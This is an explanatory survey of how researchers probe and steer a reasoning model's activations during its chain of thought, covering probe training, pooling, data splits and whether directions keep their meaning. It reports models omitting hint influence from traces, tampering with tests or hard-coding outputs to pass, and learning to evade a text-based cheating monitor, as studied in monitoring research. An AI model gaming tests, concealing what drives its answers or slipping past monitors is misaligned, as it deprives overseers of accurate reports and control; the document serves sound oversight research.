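# Reading and Altering a Reasoning Model's Activations During Its Chain of Thought

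## What it means to read and alter a model's activations while it reasons

A reasoning model is a language model that writes an extended chain of thought before its final answer. The text of one chain of thought, from its first token to the start of the answer, is called a trace. While the model writes, every layer of its network computes long lists of numbers called activations, which users never see. Researchers read activations with probes, small classifiers that predict some property of the reasoning, such as which answer the model is heading for or whether a planted hint is influencing it. Researchers also alter activations through steering, in which they add a chosen vector to the activations while the model generates and observe what it does next.

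Both techniques are older than reasoning models, but reasoning models produce longer responses. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) gave hard mathematics problems to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate the larger model's output. Its responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The model has 48 layers, so a response of average length produces about 200,000 activation vectors, one per layer for each token.

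### From one token to the next

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It passes the sequence so far, which is the question plus any trace already written, through a stack of layers, then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats.

Reasoning models run the same loop but are trained differently. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that reinforcement learning mostly rewards the final answer and doesn't directly supervise the trace. Training therefore mainly pushes the trace to lead to a rewarded answer, which doesn't require it to describe accurately how the model reached that answer.

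An activation is the vector of numbers a layer holds at one token. In Gemma-2-9B, the Google model that Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) mainly studies, that vector has 3,584 entries. Most studies take activations from the residual stream, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines as the representation that passes between layers. The stream behaves as a running sum, since each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back.

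Earlier parts of a reasoning trace affect later tokens through both the model's activations and the text it writes. In each layer, an attention step lets the current token draw on the vectors from the layer below at every earlier token, including information in those vectors that the model never put into words. The text also carries information forward because each sampled token becomes input to the model's first layer.

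Information in a model's activations reaches fewer layers than information in the text it writes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes activations as carrying information only upward through the layers and onward to later tokens. A partial result that forms at layer 20 is available to layer 21 and above from then on, but layers 1 to 20 can use it only if the model writes it down. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point.

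A calculation may have to be very long before it counts as "sufficiently long", though. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the elementary operations a model can perform in sequence between one written token and the next, and their upper bound for the largest Gemma 3 model is 11,662. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refine the measure and find that it has grown only slowly across open-weight models. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's current frontier models within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But a model designed to feed hidden vectors back into its first layer could run a long calculation without any of it appearing in words.

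### Directions, probes and steering

Most of the methods rely on the empirical assumption that a property of interest varies along a straight line, called a concept direction, in activation space. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found this for the truth of simple true/false statements in sufficiently large models.

A linear probe turns an activation h into a single score:

score = w · h + b

Here w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and w · h means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. Training chooses w and b so that examples with the property score high and examples without it score low. After that the probe is fixed, and it can produce a score at any token. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) follows a score of this kind along the trace, after a learned transformation of the activations and a running maximum. (That maximum is one form of pooling, the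 step that combines many tokens into one score.)

There is a cheaper way to find a direction, which needs no trained classifier. Average the activations over examples with the property, average them over examples without it, and subtract:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, did this for backtracking, the moments when a model drops its current approach and tries another. They lacked matched examples without backtracking, so they subtracted the average over their whole dataset. Steering then changes the activation during generation:

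h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and its sign determines whether the push is toward or away from the property. The model's weights don't change, and the layers above compute from h' instead of h. Adding the backtracking vector made the distilled DeepSeek models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

As a toy example, suppose activations have two entries and average (4, 5) on passages with backtracking and (1, 1) on passages without it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). For a new activation (2, 1), a probe with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0 gives a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Steering with α = −1 moves the activation to (1.4, 0.2), and the score becomes 0.84 + 0.16 = 1.0.

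The score fell by exactly 1 because steering along a probe's own unit direction always shifts that probe's score by α, whatever the model does next. Evidence of changed behavior therefore has to come from what the model writes afterwards, not from a lower score at the steered layer. But a large enough push in any direction may disturb the output, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares its vectors with random ones of equal length. Values of α are also hard to compare between studies. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves each vector at its raw length, while Venhoff and colleagues rescale theirs to the length of the mean activation, so α = 1 can be a different size of push in each.

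Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. If two traces with the property score 2.0 and 0.9, and two without it score 1.0 and 0.4, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not determine where to set the threshold for an alarm.

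### Why look past the text

Evidence that written reasoning can omit what influenced a model's answer came before reasoning models. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features shifted the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the explanations themselves by cutting them short, inserting mistakes, rewording them, and replacing them with rows of dots. The explanation changed the model's answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems. The dots did not improve accuracy, which counts against the idea that extra tokens help merely by giving the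 model more computing time. These explanations averaged four sentences and came from a chat model, so they are quite different from a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens.

Chen and colleagues took the hint test to reasoning models in 2025. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint had changed the answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. (Jia and Mu cite the same study for a rate under 20 percent. The second-hand figures do not quite agree, but all of them are well below half.)

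Young then tested the six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Any single rate is somewhat uncertain, because when Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That measurement error is large, but much smaller than the gap between the best and worst models.

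A hint that changes the answer must act through the network's internal states, whether or not the model ever mentions it. This is the reason to look at activations, although a probe may not be able to find the hint there.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test itself. They argue that a trace compresses a widely distributed computation into a few sentences, so a missing hint may show only that the account is incomplete. If so, drawing more traces for the same question should eventually produce one that mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was nearly 90 percent in a small Gemma model but below 50 percent in two Llama models. For hints in metadata or visual marks, the extra attempts hardly helped. The objection is a good reason not to conclude that a trace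 is fabricated just because it omits the hint. It is less useful for monitoring, because a monitor normally gets only one trace.

### Faithful, useful, causal

Some of this dispute comes from treating three properties as one. A trace is faithful when it discloses the factors that produced the answer. It is useful for monitoring when a reader can detect from it the behavior they are looking for. Its steps are causal when changing them would change the answer.

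A reasoning trace can be useful without being completely faithful, a distinction that *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes explicitly. The practical reason, which Korbak and colleagues give, is that when models exploit a flawed test or sabotage a task, they often write in the trace that they are doing so. A text monitor, which is a language model or other classifier that judges the trace from its words, can catch this even if the rest of the trace is incomplete.

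A monitor's failure doesn't show that the trace was unfaithful, either. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a panel of language models security analyses written by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, along with the code and the reference answers. The panel graded only 42 percent of the analyses correctly, because it was not good enough at judging security arguments. Always choosing the most common grade would have scored 53 percent. Yet removing a probe's direction from the DeepSeek model's activations changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is borderline evidence that the stated reasoning corresponded to something inside the model.

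Establishing whether a reasoning step is causal requires an experiment. In forced answering, a researcher cuts the trace short and makes the model answer immediately. This shows which answer the model would give at that point, which is sometimes its final answer long before the reasoning ends. Bogdan and colleagues describe how this method can miss the effect of an early plan. The plan may determine where the reasoning goes, but the forced answer will stay wrong until the model has written out the calculations the plan calls for.

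Their alternative is resampling. They generate 100 continuations from just after a given sentence and 100 from just before it. From the second set, they keep those whose first sentence differs in meaning from the given one, then compare the final answers across the two sets. On the same 20 responses, forced answering gave the most weight to calculations, while resampling gave more to plans and to backtracking.

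Resampling takes a lot of compute, and estimates from small samples are unreliable. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) draws ten continuations per sentence. It reports a case in which the model complied with a harmful request 70 percent of the time when its trace opened with "Okay" and 40 percent when it opened with "Alright". With ten samples each, that is a difference of only three continuations, which chance could easily produce. For an outcome with a 50 percent probability, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten samples and 5 with a hundred.

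How much a model's answer depends on its written steps seems to vary with how hard the task is for the model. Jia and Mu planted an error in one step of a correct solution by Gemma-2-9B and had the model continue from there. A changed number or operator led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of continuations on grade-school word problems and 64.5 percent on harder multistep arithmetic. Gemma-2-9B is not a reasoning model, and planted errors spread less in the small distilled reasoning model they also tested.

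When planting text in a reasoning trace has a weak effect, the result may understate what the reasoning steps do. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which a model may resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the outcome, but on-policy sentences, which the model itself had generated at that point in the trace, had much larger effects.

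The same study contains the clearest case of a trace that is both causal and unfaithful. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a professor's hint pulled a distilled DeepSeek model toward a wrong answer, and for each they picked a trace that did not mention the hint. When they put longer and longer portions of these traces into a prompt without the hint, the model gave the hinted answer more often. The increase was usually gradual and did not occur at any one sentence. The text carried the hint's influence through a series of small choices about what to recall and when to double-check, so a text monitor would have had little to flag.

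Traces can also help a model without being sound arguments. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models with 124 million parameters on synthetic word problems in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6 percent of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. Models trained on lightly scrambled traces wrote no valid traces, yet they were about as accurate as models trained on clean ones. These results show that a model can benefit from invalid traces, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in large models, because the models were very small and the problems were all of one kind.

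Probes and steering might reveal what the text leaves out, but that depends on three open questions. The first is whether a direction found at some tokens still marks the same property hundreds of sentences later. The second is whether probes detect information missing from the trace or mostly what is already in its words. Li and colleagues' probes for steps in the security reasoning reached AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers that had only the text did about as well. The third is whether steering that changes the output has changed the reasoning, the answer or only the wording. Jia and Mu could predict from activations whether Gemma would follow a planted error or get past it, but steering along the probe's direction did not switch the model from one to the other.

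## Training a probe on reasoning traces

Fitting a probe to activations is quick. Kortukov and colleagues did it in seconds to minutes on one CPU, but producing the labels took 4 to 40 hours on up to four GPUs for each model and behavior. What a probe measures depends mainly on choices made before fitting: which property to predict, what label to give each point of a trace, where to get the text, which layers and tokens to read, how to combine tokens, and how to split the problems between training and testing.

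### What to predict

A probe can be trained to detect something already in the text, such as whether a sentence backtracks, or to predict something that hasn't happened yet. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a reasoning model would eventually choose. They used the model's own final answer as the label, even when it was wrong, so the probes predict the model's choice rather than the correct answer. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, the main target is whether the final response will be harmful. A classifier called WildGuard labels the responses, so its mistakes carry over into the results.

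Seemingly similar targets can produce very different probes. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-8B solve programming problems in up to three turns, with feedback from visible tests between turns. In one version of the task, the model could rewrite the tests as well as its solution. It often tampered with the tests instead of fixing the code, but the result usually failed.

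Jiang and colleagues labeled these solutions in two ways. An attempt label marks any shortcut, such as weakening a test or hard-coding the expected output. A success label marks a shortcut only if the solution passes the visible tests and fails a hidden set. In the training data with editable tests, 11,003 solutions contained a shortcut, but only 294 counted as successes. Under the success labels, nearly all solutions with shortcuts were therefore in the same class as honest ones.

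On new problems with editable tests, activation monitors trained on labels for whether a shortcut succeeded distinguished shortcut attempts from honest solutions with AUROCs of 0.133 to 0.650. At 0.133, the honest solution gets a higher score than the shortcut attempt in about 87 percent of pairs. Monitors trained on labels for whether a shortcut was attempted reached 0.962 to 0.998. When the tests were read-only, most shortcuts in the training data succeeded, so the two kinds of label largely agreed and the choice between them mattered much less.

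Across both versions of the task, the best monitor that used only activations from the model's own generation scored 0.987. Adding simple features of the finished files raised that to 0.997, but those features alone scored 0.985. The clearer advantage of activations is that they are available early. The activation monitor scored 0.949 with three quarters of the final turn written.

The monitor also worked as a training penalty. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight times the monitor's score (between 0 and 1). Without the penalty, the model cheated in 82 to 91 percent of its passing solutions. Weights of 2 and 10 cut that to between 1 and 5 percent and raised honest passes from 5–8 percent of attempts to 27–32 percent. Smaller weights were much less effective, leaving cheating in 30 percent of passing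 solutions at a weight of 1 and 81 percent at 0.5. With weights that low, a cheating solution that passes can still earn more than an honest one that fails.

All of these results come from code generation, not long reasoning. Each turn had a limit of 600 tokens, about a seventh of the average response in Bogdan and colleagues' mathematics experiments. The main prompts also included an instruction to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", but Jiang and colleagues found that removing that phrase made little difference to how often the model cheated when the tests were editable.

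### Labeling each point of a trace

A trace has thousands of tokens but only one outcome. The easiest approach is to label every point in the trace with that outcome. Boppana and colleagues do this by cutting each trace at random places and training the probe to predict the final answer from what came before the cut.

The drawback is that the outcome may still be undecided at the point where the label applies. Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt from four open-weight reasoning models and looked at six behaviors, including refusing a harmful request, obeying an instruction injected into a document, and siding with a user who is wrong. Depending on the model and behavior, between 23 and 88 percent of prompts produced some responses that showed the behavior and some that didn't. If a model complies in six attempts out of ten, a label of "complies" at the first sentence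 of one trace partly reflects chance.

Their remedy is to label each point with a probability, which they estimate by resampling after each sentence k:

label at sentence k = (continuations that show the behavior) / (all continuations)

The label is the fraction of continuations that comply, so it is 0.7 if seven of ten do. Ten responses per prompt are labeled this way. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts the label from one activation, taken at the end of the sentence from a single layer near the middle of the network or somewhat later.

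On 100 prompts outside the training set, the probes identified the more likely outcome with 64 to 91 percent accuracy, exceeding 70 percent in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behavior. The predicted probabilities were off by 0.2 to 0.3 on average for the three multiple-choice behaviors, and typically by 0.1 to 0.2 for the other three. In every case, the error was smaller than the error from always predicting the dataset average.

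These accuracies are hard to interpret without base rates. gpt-oss-20b normally chose the wealth-seeking answer in only 7.7 percent of its responses, so a probe that always predicted "no" would be right most of the time. Label noise, however, makes a probe look less accurate than it is. When each label comes from ten continuations and the true probability is 50 percent, even a perfect probe would seem to be off by 12 percentage points on average.

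The main text gives the number of continuations as ten, but the appendix gives 30 for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which produced the example of traces that open with "Okay" or "Alright". If 30 is right, the gap in that example was nine continuations instead of three and is less likely to be due to chance.

Kortukov and colleagues then trained an identical probe using only activations from the final answers, where the behavior has either happened or not. This is close to how researchers usually build steering vectors. The new probe predicted the outcome poorly in the early and middle parts of the trace. It improved in the last third, and on the final answers it did about as well as the first probe.

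They conclude that models have two kinds of internal feature for a behavior. Detection features mark a behavior that is already in the text, while prediction features track how likely it is to appear later. There is good evidence that a probe trained on finished answers predicts later behavior poorly. It is less clear that the two kinds of feature are separate, because the training sets differ in both timing and type of text. One set is answer text from after the decision, and the other is mostly reasoning text from before it. A probe might fail to transfer simply because activations look different in the two kinds of writing.

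It is also unclear how much of the forecast comes from hidden plans. By the middle of a trace, the model may have written several sentences in favor of complying, and a careful reader could predict the same outcome from them. The baselines were random guessing and the dataset average, neither of which uses the text.

### Whose text to train on

On-policy data, which is text the model itself generated, matches the text a probe will be used on. However, researchers have to generate and label the traces, which may contain few examples of rare behaviors. Off-policy data takes less work, because researchers can run existing labeled text through the model to collect activations.

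*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* compares four kinds of training data for harmfulness probes in seven reasoning models. The first kind, on-policy data, uses each model's own prompts and traces. The second uses raw conversations from existing safety datasets. The third puts those conversations in a fixed template that introduces each one as possibly containing harmful content and ends with the unfinished sentence "The above content is". The fourth uses a similar template but leaves out the user's prompt. The table shows the reported AUROCs, averaged over the seven models, for probes that read only the last token, average over tokens, or take the maximum over tokens.

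| Training data | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy traces | 0.855 | 0.954 | 0.960 |
| Raw conversations | 0.787 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| Template | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| Template, response only | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.878 |

The paper concludes that templates perform nearly as well as on-policy data. This is fair for the five Qwen and Llama models, where templates average 0.954 and on-policy traces 0.965 with the maximum. For the two Gemma models, the maximum gives 0.84 with templates and 0.95 with on-policy traces, although the difference disappears with averaging instead of the maximum. Templates also have no consistent advantage over raw conversations.

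Harmfulness may be an unusually easy case for borrowed text, since datasets of labeled harmful conversations already exist. The same paper used templates to train probes for mistakes in mathematics, and those probes did much worse. With the maximum, their AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 on competition problems and from 0.31 to 0.76 on grade-school word problems. The paper made no on-policy comparison for mathematics, so the low scores could come from the templates or from the difficulty of the task.

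Off-policy data is also a problem when the model itself is changing, because text from an earlier version may no longer resemble what the model writes now. Jiang and colleagues cite Kirch and colleagues' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) as a reason to question whether probes generalize in this case. Their own experiments include a failure of a text classifier based on word frequencies, not of a probe. After 240 steps of training with this classifier as the penalty, its AUROC on the model's new solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. The model had learned to cheat in code with few comments, which the classifier scored as honest. An activation monitor not used in this training still flagged 96 percent of the shortcuts.

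### Layers and tokens

Early layers are usually a poor place to look for properties like harmfulness. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* tests a 32-layer model layer by layer, using pooled activations from the prompt and response. The AUROC rises from 0.64 at the first layer to about 0.95 a little before the middle, stays between 0.93 and 0.95 for most of the second half, and drops to 0.91 at the last layer. Boppana and colleagues could decode the final answer to a multiple-choice question from the second half of the layers in DeepSeek-R1 and the last three quarters in GPT-OSS 120B.

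Some researchers combine several layers instead of choosing one. The harmfulness probes with a maximum in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* read every second layer, starting roughly a third of the way or halfway through the network, compute a score at each, and learn how to weight the scores. This works about as well as the best single layer and removes the need to search for it. However, the combined probes have 46 to 86 million parameters, which makes them much larger than a linear probe with its single weight vector.

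The last token is a natural place to read because attention lets it draw on everything before it. But its activation also helps predict the next word, so it can differ a lot between a comma and a number. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, the probability from a last-token probe changes by an average of 0.26 between neighboring tokens. A monitor with a fixed threshold would therefore switch on and off throughout the trace.

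Boppana and colleagues also found that linear probes on single tokens predicted the final answer at near-chance accuracy, at every layer and position. Kortukov and colleagues got much better results with single tokens, but they probed only the ends of sentences and predicted a different property in smaller models. Sentence ends might be more comparable with one another than arbitrary tokens, but neither study tested this directly.

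### Pooling

Suppose a linear probe gives token t the score s_t = w · h_t + b, and the trace so far has T tokens. The simplest ways to pool the scores are the average, the maximum and the cumulative maximum:

average = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T) / T

maximum = the largest of s_1, …, s_T

cumulative maximum at token t = the largest of s_1, …, s_t

The maximum gives one number for a finished trace, but the cumulative maximum gives a number at every token, so it can run while the model is writing.

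Attention pooling learns which tokens to count. A second learned vector q gives each token a relevance q · h_t, and the token's weight is its share of the exponentials:

a_t = exp(q · h_t) / (exp(q · h_1) + … + exp(q · h_T))

attention score = a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + … + a_T s_T

In the five-token example below, only the third token carries a strong signal. The relevances are 0, 0, 1.79, 0 and 0, and their exponentials are about 1, 1, 6, 1 and 1.

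| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Running average | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Cumulative maximum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After five tokens, the last-token reading is −0.1, which misses the signal. The average is 0.5, the maximum is 2.0, and the attention score is 0.02 + 0.01 + 1.2 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 1.25.

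If 95 more tokens follow, each with a score and a relevance of 0, the average falls to 0.025. The attention score also falls, to about 0.12, because the small weights on the added tokens add up. The maximum stays at 2.0, but it would be 2.0 even if the third token were a false alarm.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* uses a slightly different cumulative maximum. It transforms each activation with a small neural network, keeps the largest value so far in each entry of the transformed vector, and then computes a score from those values. This score can fall. Suppose the transformed vectors at two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the final weights are (1, −0.5). The score is 1 after the first token. After the second, the stored maximum is (1, 2), so the score is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also takes the maximum entry by entry,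 but only within each reasoning step, so an early peak doesn't persist for the whole trace.

Over the 28 combinations of model and training data in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, last-token probes averaged an AUROC of 0.720, average pooling 0.913 and max-pooling 0.925. Last-token probes did worse than both alternatives in every combination. The comparison between average and last token is a clean test of pooling, because both use the same Gaussian classifier. Max-pooling came with the larger neural probe, so its lead of about one point could be due to either the pooling or the probe. (An earlier version of the paper had average pooling near chance, which turned out to be a rounding error from low-precision arithmetic.)

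The 0.720 average also combines very different cases. Last-token probes averaged 0.855 when trained on the models' own traces and 0.533 on response-only templates. One likely reason is that the last token of a template ends a leading phrase such as "The above content is", while the last token of a trace could be almost anything. Pooling still helps when probes are trained on the models' own traces, but max-pooling's lead over last-token probes shrinks from about 20 points to about 10.

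Boppana and colleagues' attempt to read the final answer succeeded once they used attention pooling. They trained one attention probe per layer on randomly cut traces, so that it would work at any length, and evaluated it at every position. The probes were trained on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but also worked on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Further training on 20 questions made almost no difference.

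Other results favor different kinds of pooling. Jiang and colleagues compared four methods on code and got similar scores: 0.971 for the last token, 0.974 for the average, 0.982 for attention, and 0.987 for MultiMax, which in their version averages the eight highest token scores. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested three measures of corporate responsibility, and last-token pooling was best on one and max-pooling on the other two.

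A probe can also perform worse if the pooling changes after training. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that directions fitted at the last token lost up to 0.10 in AUROC when scored by the maximum over all tokens instead. A direction that separates examples at one position may not separate them at others, so this is weak evidence against max-pooling itself, but it is a good reason to use the same pooling at evaluation as in training.

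The choice of pooling method matters more as the text gets longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long prompts that hid such requests in harmless code. Probes with average pooling missed 99 percent of the requests and those with attention pooling missed 88 percent, which is consistent with the dilution in the toy example. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate to 1.3 percent but took 22 times the resources.

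A fix that needed less compute was to take attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keep the highest one. This probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 3.0 percent of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2 percent of long harmless prompts. A MultiMax probe missed only 0.4 percent but raised false alarms on 7.8 percent, because a longer text has more chances to produce a single misleadingly high score. The tests used user prompts of up to a million tokens, not reasoning traces, and averaging may dilute a signal much less over a few thousand tokens.

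### Splitting the data

Neighboring tokens have similar activations, and responses to the same prompt share a topic and often an outcome. If a researcher splits the activations at random, the same problem can appear in both training and test, and the probe can predict the outcome it was trained on for that problem. Researchers can prevent this by assigning each problem entirely to training or test. Kortukov and colleagues used separate sets of 100 prompts. When Jiang and colleagues moved 125 problems to their test set, they also removed 18,083 other solutions to those problems from the training data.

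Even after a clean split, differences between problems can raise a probe's score. Cheating is more common on some problems than others, so a monitor can rank solutions fairly well by judging the problem alone. Jiang and colleagues therefore compute an AUROC separately for each problem that has both honest and cheating solutions, and average the results. A prompted language model that read the finished code scored 0.922 over all test solutions together but only 0.785 by this measure, while the scores of their best monitors barely changed.

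Choices of layer, pooling and training run need the same care. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains each attention probe from three random starting points and averages the scores. Kramár and colleagues train 100 versions and keep the one that does best on a separate validation set. Choosing it on the test set would inflate the reported score.

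This mistake can reverse a finding. An earlier draft of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* tested whether the shape of a probe's score over time predicts mathematical errors better than the final score does. It trained and tested classifiers on parts of the same evaluation set and kept the best of three for each case. The shape seemed to help. When the classifiers were trained on a different dataset, the advantage disappeared for five of the seven models, and for those five, predictions on grade-school problems were substantially worse than with the final score alone.

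Splitting the training and test data by problem shows whether a probe works on new problems of a familiar kind. New kinds of problem are a harder test, even when the model stays the same. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on competition mathematics reached an AUROC of only 0.630 on grade-school word problems.

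## Testing whether a direction keeps its meaning along a trace

The data can also change within a single trace. Researchers often fit a direction at one kind of token and then read it at thousands of others, which works only if the direction means the same thing throughout. To check this, they can fit directions separately at different positions and measure the angle between them, use a probe fitted at one position to classify activations at another, or test whether the score still follows the property it was meant to measure. A direction can pass one of these checks and fail another.

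### Why the tests can disagree

Suppose activations have two entries, and early in a trace they are (1, 1) when a property is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. One probe reads only the first entry and another reads only the second, each with a threshold of 0.5. Both classify perfectly, but their directions are at right angles, so the cosine between them is 0. (Identical directions have a cosine of 1, and opposite ones −1.)

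Suppose that later in the trace the first entry of every activation is 2 higher, giving (3, 1) and (2, 0). The probe that reads the first entry still ranks the two cases correctly, so its AUROC is 1.0. But both scores are above the 0.5 threshold, so the probe flags every activation.

Both effects occur in real models. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) fitted separate probes to a model before and after reinforcement learning. The learned direction rotated, mainly in the middle and late layers, but the probes stayed predictive. The paper compares two versions of a model rather than two points in a trace, but it shows that a low cosine between two learned directions is poor evidence that a property has become unreadable.

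*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) encountered the threshold problem when it applied a truth probe trained on plain statements to the same kind of statements in a chat format. The probe came close to the ceiling of about 0.98 for a probe used in its training format. Only the constant offset had changed, so the paper reports differences between scores rather than absolute scores.

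The angle and the accuracy don't establish what a direction represents. The same paper warns that its truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Truth and likelihood mostly coincide for ordinary facts, so a probe for likelihood would look like a truth probe. Telling them apart requires statements where truth and likelihood conflict, such as plausible falsehoods, and a trace may not contain any.

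### Measuring agreement between positions

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, summarize the agreement among directions from K positions in one number. Each direction u_p has length 1, and m is their average:

m = (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_K) / K

S = (K × ‖m‖² − 1) / (K − 1)

Here ‖m‖ is the length of m. If all the directions are identical, m also has length 1 and S is 1. If they point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, m is short, and S is close to 0.

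S is the same thing as the average cosine between pairs of directions. Squaring the length of the sum u_1 + … + u_K multiplies every vector by every vector, including itself. The K products of a vector with itself are each 1, and every other pair appears twice. If C is the sum of the cosines over all pairs, then:

‖u_1 + … + u_K‖² = K + 2C

Dividing by K² gives ‖m‖², so K × ‖m‖² − 1 = 2C / K, and therefore:

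S = 2C / (K × (K − 1))

There are K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs, so this is C divided by the number of pairs.

Suppose three unit vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The sum of the cosines, C, is 1.8, so the squared length of the vectors' sum is 3 + 3.6 = 6.6, and ‖m‖² is 6.6 / 9 ≈ 0.733. The formula gives S = (2.2 − 1) / 2 = 0.6, which matches the mean of the three cosines, (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3.

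Anyone who plans to fit a probe early in a trace and use it late needs the cosine between the early and late directions, which an average like S doesn't show. If those vectors come from the start, middle and end of a trace, and the 0.4 is between the start and the end, the early and late directions are 66 degrees apart. S would be the same if all three cosines were 0.6.

The average pairwise cosine can also measure how much steering vectors vary between tokens. Most steering methods add the same vector at every token, which would give an average of 1.0. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes a method that learns a different vector for each token, and their average pairwise cosine was 0.294, or about 73 degrees. Vectors for nearby tokens were more similar than those for distant ones, and vectors for prompt tokens differed from those for generated tokens. These were not reasoning traces,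 and the best vector to add may vary between tokens even if the concept's direction doesn't.

### Correctness in a small search model

Nwadike and colleagues wanted to know whether a model has a direction in its activations for being on the right track, and whether pushing the activations along it helps. In ordinary reasoning it is hard to tell whether a half-finished argument can still succeed, so they built ChainSearch, a task based on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target between 100 and 999.

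The model writes out every move and the numbers that remain. When it abandons a line of search, it writes BACK and restores an earlier state. In one example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The model multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, goes back, multiplies 10 by 50 to get 500, and subtracts 75. It ends by writing the full expression as its answer.

This setup allows two kinds of label. Reachability records whether the current numbers can still produce the target without going back, so it can change several times in one trace. Final-answer correctness records whether the finished expression is right, and it is the same at every token. (The paper's own illustration of an unreachable state is mistaken. After the first move above, the numbers 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 can still make 425, as 450 − (3 × 50 ÷ 10 + 10). The slip is in an example and doesn't show that the labels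 in the experiments are wrong.)

The model has 3 million parameters and four layers. Nwadike and colleagues trained it from scratch, first on 6.9 million exploratory traces and then on about 808,000 solutions from a search algorithm. It solved 71 percent of new problems, which left many failures to study. They collected another 115,367 traces for the analysis and kept all problems with the same target in the same split, because such problems can have nearly identical solutions.

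They constructed directions in three ways: by taking the weight vector of a linear probe, by taking the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect cases, and by direct optimization. Direct optimization freezes the model and searches for the vector that, when added to the activations, makes a correct final expression most likely. They did this throughout the network, including at individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from earlier tokens to the current one.

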